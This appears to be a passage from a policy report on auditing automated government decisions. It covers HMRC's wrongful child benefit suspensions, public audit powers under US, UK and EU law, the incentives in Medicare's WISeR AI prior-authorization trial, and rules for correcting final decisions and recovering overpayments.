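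Calls, not complaints, alerted HMRC in mid-October 2025. Members of Parliament and journalists were raising the alarm at about the same time. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that parents in England had the same problem as hundreds in Northern Ireland. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped opening them at the end of the month.

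### How many suspensions were wrong

HMRC first gave a full count in January 2026. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants by the end of December. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, listed the rest as 1,109 who had broken the rules and 5,637 whose cases were still open. HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to 72 per cent of the claimants if everyone with an open case was ineligible, and to 95 per cent if they were all eligible. This is the same calculation as for the Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed.

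The true figure turned out to be outside that range. HMRC had counted some cases that it had assessed but in which it had never opened an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In September Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave corrected figures for each month:

| Date | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Lowest possible share wrongly suspended | Highest possible share |
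|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 | 72% | 95% |
| December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 54% | 96% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 55% | 79% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 58% | 60% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 61% | 61% |

The bounds allow for missing answers, but they hold only if the existing answers are right. In December those answers were wrong by more than 4,000 cases. The July figure is also slightly above February's upper limit, probably because some people whom HMRC had found ineligible asked it to reconsider and won.

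The cases closed by December overstated the share of suspensions that were wrong, because people with a British job or a ready answer were cleared first. On the corrected figures, 92 per cent of the suspensions in those cases were wrong, but only about one in six of the 10,000 cases then open ended with a finding that the claimant was eligible.

Even the 61 per cent figure depends on how HMRC treated people who did not answer its letters and calls. It ended their payments and, PublicTechnology reports, deemed them to have left the country. Many presumably had, but others may have moved house within Britain or given up on the form. If one in ten of the 9,300 people found ineligible was in fact entitled, the share wrongly suspended would be 64 per cent. To find out how many were entitled, HMRC could draw a random sample of those who never replied and look for their children in school records.

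After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may in fact live abroad. Its press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared when it brought back the payroll check.

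The payroll check could also have served as an early audit. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries before it sped up in mid-September. If experienced staff had run the check on a random 100 of them, they would have expected to find about 22 people with British jobs, assuming the early cases were like the later ones. In the pilot, such people never had their payments suspended. HMRC could have stopped at that point, and some 2,000 families would have been affected instead of nearly 24,000.

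The problem in Northern Ireland might have been found even earlier, during the pilot. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 claimants there, or 90 per cent, were eligible. An HMRC official told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few to reveal a problem. But if the rate in the pilot had been anywhere near 90 per cent, 140 cases would have been enough to show it, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Either the pilot's payroll check had removed most of the eligible claimants, or nobody had calculated a separate figure for Northern Ireland.

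### What reports of failures leave out

A random sample can establish that 5 per cent of decisions are wrong without explaining why. Case reports are much better at explaining errors, because investigators can interview staff and read internal papers. The National Audit Office learned in this way that HMRC had dropped its payroll check because it was short of experienced workers. Testers at other agencies could use such details to write seeded cases, starting with a claimant who never saw the letter, a worker with six months' income, a law that changed last week and a traveller who came home by another route.

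But we can't use these reports to estimate how often automated systems fail in this way because, as Citron argued, milder faults are more likely to stay hidden. Suppose there are 20 faulty systems that do severe harm and 80 that do mild harm. If investigators discover half of the severe failures and one in twenty of the mild ones, they will write 14 reports, 10 of them about severe harm. A reader would wrongly conclude that faulty systems are few and that most of them are disastrous. The reports also leave out systems that work well, so we can't use them to calculate what share of systems go wrong.

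All four cases became public because of people who had lost money, so they are an even poorer guide to wrongful grants. The best evidence of how common wrongful grants are comes from HMRC's pilot, which began with a random sample of claimants.

Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. HMRC's weekly calls rose from 4 per cent of open enquiries in mid-September to 13 per cent by the end of the month. But they had already reached 10 per cent in mid-August, when the project was small, and HMRC expected more calls as it grew. To judge whether HMRC should have stopped the rollout at 13 per cent, an auditor would need the same figures from projects that caused no trouble.

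## Powers to audit and to correct decisions after the appeal deadline

The National Audit Office could find out why HMRC had dropped its payroll check because it has a legal right to read HMRC's papers. An auditor without such a right depends on what the organisation agrees to show her. The main public powers to examine automated decisions differ in whether they reach individual files and in who picks the cases:

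| Who examines the decisions | What they can see | Who picks the cases | What they can do about an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general and the UK National Audit Office | Individual files in public programmes | The auditor | Recommend a correction |
| Data-protection authorities | Individual files that contain personal data | The authority | Order changes and impose fines |
| Yearly auditors under the EU Digital Services Act | Procedures, and decisions that test them | The auditor, whom the platform hires | Recommend changes |
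| Researchers under the same Act | Data that a regulator approves | The researcher proposes and the regulator decides | Publish the findings |
| Organisations that use high-risk AI, under the EU AI Act | Their own decisions | The organisation | Correct its own decisions |
| Fundamental-rights bodies, under the EU AI Act | Documents, and sometimes a test of the system | Nobody has to draw a sample of decisions | Use their powers under other laws |

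### Inspectors general and national audit offices

A US inspector general may see all of her department's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors. She decides what to audit and draws her own sample, so she can examine decisions that nobody has appealed. The National Audit Office may ask for any document it reasonably needs but may not question the merits of government policy.

Both can make recommendations but cannot change a decision. A department may reject the recommendations, as the VA partly did after the audit of its survivor benefits. Their audits cover public spending, so they have no general power to audit an employer's hiring software or a bank's loan refusals.

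An inspector general's independence depends partly on the president. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the VA and the health department, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Agencies can also audit their own contractors. When CMS audits private Medicare plans, it picks the cases itself. Commenters were concerned about new wording under which CMS would select a minimum number of cases in each area instead of a maximum. A minimum is better for an auditor because she can draw more cases if the first ones show problems.

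### Data-protection authorities and the Digital Services Act

Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority can demand any information it needs from an organisation, audit how the organisation uses personal data and enter its premises. In 2020 the Dutch authority found that the tax administration had unlawfully used people's nationality in its work on childcare benefits, including in a model that helped select applications for checks. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million the following year.

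The authority did not need an appeal from each parent to reach that finding. But its job was to judge how the tax administration had used the data, and it could not decide which parents were entitled to the benefit. Such an authority can order an agency to correct a claimant's wrongly recorded income, but another body may still have to order the agency to pay her.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors get access to data and premises and choose their own samples. If their opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow their recommendations or why it won't.

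The auditor's main task is to check whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as giving users reasons when it removes their posts. A platform could meet these duties and still remove many posts by mistake. As in company accounting, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, although the Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

Platforms must also send their reasons for each removal or restriction, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can draw a random sample from it, but they cannot judge whether a removal was right without seeing the post. The database also omits posts that a platform wrongly left online.

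Article 40 may fill the first gap. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must be studying "systemic risks", which include harm to freedom of expression, so a study of wrongful removals could qualify. The platform may ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

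### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, organisations that use "high-risk" AI, for example to decide on benefits, jobs or credit, must monitor the system according to its supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act does not require them to recheck a random sample of decisions. Six months is also short for an audit that can start only after the appeal deadline has passed.

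National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI products to organise a test of the system. A paired test could reveal discrimination even if no one has complained, but an equality body that wants the files of rejected applicants needs a power under another law.

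The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not have applied to Colorado's invalid income limit for cancer patients.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, argue that neither Parliament nor the courts adequately scrutinise the British government's automated systems. They count at least 55 such systems and note that people often learn of one only after something has gone wrong. They propose compulsory impact assessments before a system is used, and algorithmic audits as part of the government's duty to be open with the court in judicial review. Such an audit could reveal errors in many people's cases, but it would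 take place only after somebody had sued.

### A lawsuit over Medicare's AI reviews

People can also sue to get documents. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. A different technology company in each of six states reviews requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies may approve a request using AI alone, but a clinician must review every denial.

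The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for records of the programme on 29 January. It sued on 25 March, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that EFF had received about 1,800 pages by the end of October. The pages include contracts, status reports, a guide to CMS's audits and applications from 66 companies.

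EFF found that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready.

According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026), CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the first three months about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. It ordered Virtix to produce a plan to correct its performance. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings about Virtix concerned delays, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

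HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, claims that the records show "thousands of inappropriate denials". A count of denials cannot show that they were inappropriate. EFF cannot check a random sample itself, because freedom-of-information law exempts most private medical files from disclosure.

### How the WISeR contractors earn money

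CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains how the companies earn money from denials. For each denied request that qualifies, CMS pays

B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q

where B is what Medicare pays on average when patients in the area have the treatment, D is the share of claims for it that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary before the trial, and Q is a multiplier for quality. If B is $2,000 and D is 3 per cent, a company with a good quality score earns $485. It earns nothing for an approval.

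The company loses its fee if it approves a repeat request within 120 days, or if an appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. To appeal, however, the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the bill denied. If the patient goes without the treatment, no appeal is possible, and the company keeps its fee.

Q is 100 per cent for companies that earn at least 85 per cent of the available quality points, and never falls below 90 per cent. A company that made 1,000 correct denials with Q at 100 per cent would earn $485 for each, or $485,000. If it also made 150 wrong denials that nobody overturned, and Q fell to 90 per cent as a result, it would earn $436.50 for each of 1,150 denials, or about $502,000. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

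CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time because they bear the cost of every repeat review and receive only one payment per patient for each treatment. It can also withhold payments or remove a company from the programme. In the example, the quality multiplier does not make the wrong denials unprofitable, so the threat of these penalties would have to deter them.

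CMS also plans to audit regularly whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's rules. A high rate of improper decisions lowers a company's quality score and may lead to corrective action. These audits could find wrongful denials that nobody appealed if CMS selects the cases itself and includes patients who never had the treatment.

Some approvals get little checking. A company can exempt a doctor from review once she has made at least ten requests and it has approved at least 90 per cent of them. It may then ask her for no more than ten sets of records a year, although it can check her claims by other reasonable means. If all ten sets were in order, up to 26 per cent of her claims could still be improper, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

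In the first six months, use of steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and use of the other treatments by 19.5 per cent in the six states, compared with the rest of the country. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary" (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Even a perfect sample of denials would only partly answer this, because some doctors may have stopped requesting authorization, and their patients would have no denial on file.

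### The case for leaving old decisions alone

A wrong decision that an auditor finds after the appeal deadline has usually become final. There are good reasons for finality. Witnesses forget and employers throw away payroll records, so if an agency decides a case again after eight years, the new decision may be less accurate than the original. A deadline encourages people to object while the agency can still stop repeating the mistake, and it lets the agency plan its budget. People who were awarded money can spend it without worrying about having to repay it.

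Most of these reasons are weaker when the agency owes the money. A woman whose benefit claim was wrongly refused has not made plans that depend on the refusal. If the software misapplied a rule to facts that the agency recorded correctly, the evidence is still in the file. The case for the deadline also depends on her having been able to object in time, which is doubtful if her letter gave no reasons. The cost to the agency is still a concern, and it can be large when the same error affected thousands of people.

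### Rules that override the deadline

Germany gives claimants unusually strong protection. Under section 44 of Book X of its Social Code, an agency that wrongly withheld a social benefit must withdraw the decision even after it has become final. This applies whether the agency misread the law or relied on incorrect facts, unless the claimant deliberately gave false information. The claimant can request the withdrawal years later, and the agency should act without a request once it discovers the error. Agencies are generally understood to have no duty to search their files for such errors, so an audit can give them a reason to act by finding the errors.

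The law limits the arrears. The agency normally pays them for up to four years, counted back from the start of the year in which it withdraws the decision or the claimant asks it to. Suppose it has underpaid a man by €60 a month since January 2018 and corrects the error at the end of June 2026. He lost €6,120 but receives only €3,240, for the 54 months since January 2022. For basic income support, which goes to the poorest claimants, the limit is one year, so he would receive €1,080.

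In the United States, SSA has more discretion. It may reopen a decision for any reason within 12 months of the first notice. For retirement and disability insurance, it may reopen within four years for "good cause", such as important new evidence or an obvious mistake. After that, it can still correct a denial if the error is clerical or plain from the evidence it had at the time. For Supplemental Security Income, which goes to people with little money, the good-cause limit is two years, and after that SSA can generally reopen only for fraud or something similar. Claimants usually cannot challenge a refusal to reopen in court, as the Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977).

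The United States, Germany and Britain are less generous when the agency misinterpreted the law. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) does not accept a change in legal interpretation as good cause to reopen a decision. In German unemployment insurance, if settled case law rejects the agency's reading of a rule, people with final decisions get corrected payments only from the time the case law became settled. British law similarly limits arrears when a later court or tribunal ruling reveals the mistake.

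Software can apply a misreading of the law to everybody. An auditor who finds a faulty rule should record whether the code departed from the agency's policy or followed a policy that was itself unlawful, because an agency will usually find it easier to correct past decisions when the error was in the programming than when it was in the agency's legal interpretation. Illinois made the second kind of error when it programmed its Medicaid system to match its own misunderstanding of federal guidance.

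### A British mass correction

In one British case, a lot of money depended on that distinction. From 2011 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance. It put many of them on the version based on past National Insurance contributions, without checking whether a low income entitled them to more. Because they were receiving a benefit, they had little reason to suspect they were underpaid.

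DWP knew of individual underpayments by 2013, according to the National Audit Office, but did not work out at the time how many people it had underpaid. When it began correcting the cases, it planned to pay arrears only from 21 October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, challenged the cut-off in court. In July 2018 the government agreed to pay arrears from the date each person had moved to the new benefit.

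DWP reviewed about 600,000 cases and repaid £613 million to about 118,000 people, roughly one case in five, at an average of £5,200 per person. Staff had to ask many claimants about their income and household because the department had never collected the facts it needed. An agency that has the right facts and needs only to fix its code could rerun the cases by computer.

Paying arrears does not undo all the harm. In 2022 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about British public bodies, reported that DWP had underpaid a woman by about £80 a week for five years. She had struggled to heat her home and buy food while her health got worse. DWP repaid her nearly £20,000, and the Ombudsman recommended another £7,500 for the hardship. She had to complain to get this compensation, and most of the other 118,000 people had not complained.

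### Recovering wrongful grants

An audit of grants will also find people who received money they should not have had. Some lied, and an agency has a strong case for recovering the money from them. Others answered every question truthfully but were paid because the software made a mistake.

The best argument for recovering money from the second group is fairness to people whom the agency correctly refused. If two women have the same income and neither is entitled to help, it seems arbitrary to let one keep $2,000 because a program misread her form. The money also belongs to the public, and a recipient who knows she will never have to repay has less reason to report a payment that looks too high.

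But she may have spent the money on rent, or turned down extra work because she thought she had enough. She also had no way to test the software, which the agency wrote or bought and could have tested. US law accounts for this by requiring SSA to waive an overpayment if the recipient was not at fault and recovery would leave her unable to meet ordinary living costs or would otherwise be unfair. Recipients normally have to ask for the waiver, so those who do not understand the letter may repay money they could legally have kept. In April 2025 SSA set its default recovery rate for retirement and disability insurance at half of each monthly payment.

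Britain has stricter rules for Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions can recover an overpayment even if its own mistake caused it, though it may choose to waive the debt. In Germany, by contrast, an agency generally cannot reclaim a benefit from someone who reasonably trusted the decision and has spent the money. Recipients lose this protection if they gave false information intentionally or through gross negligence, or if the mistake should have been obvious to them.

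Recovery can also cost more than it brings in. Suppose the invented agency traces 4,500 wrongful grants to a faulty rule, spends $80 pursuing each debt, and collects half of what people owe. It gains $70 per case, or $315,000 in all, if the average debt is $300, but loses $30 per case if the average is $100.

Some British carers' debts for overpaid Carer's Allowance may be wrong. In 2025–26, a carer who earned more than £196 in a week lost her whole allowance of £83.30 for that week, so one who earned £1 too much every week for a year owed £4,331.60. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) received earnings data from the tax authority, but for years it investigated only about half of the resulting warnings, so small mistakes grew into large debts. In 2025 an independent review found that DWP's guidance on averaging irregular earnings had been flawed for years. The government agreed to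 re-examine about 200,000 cases and expected to cancel or reduce the debts of roughly 26,000 people.

A third approach is to correct only future payments. This stops further losses, avoids creating debts and is simple to explain. The recipient still needs notice and a chance to object, because the auditors may be wrong and she may need time to find other income. However, the public bears the whole past loss, including money paid to people who knew about the error and kept quiet. An agency could reduce this problem by seeking repayment only from recipients it can show knew about the error.

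Random sampling also complicates the recovery of wrongful payments. In the invented agency's audit, reviewers found six wrongful grants in a sample of 200 and estimated a total of 4,500. If the agency recovers money from the six recipients, they have to repay because a computer happened to draw their names, while almost everyone else who was wrongly paid keeps the money. The agency could promise before the audit not to reclaim past payments from anyone in the sample who was not at fault. At $300 each, this would cost the agency at most $1,800, and claimants might be more willing to answer investigators' questions.
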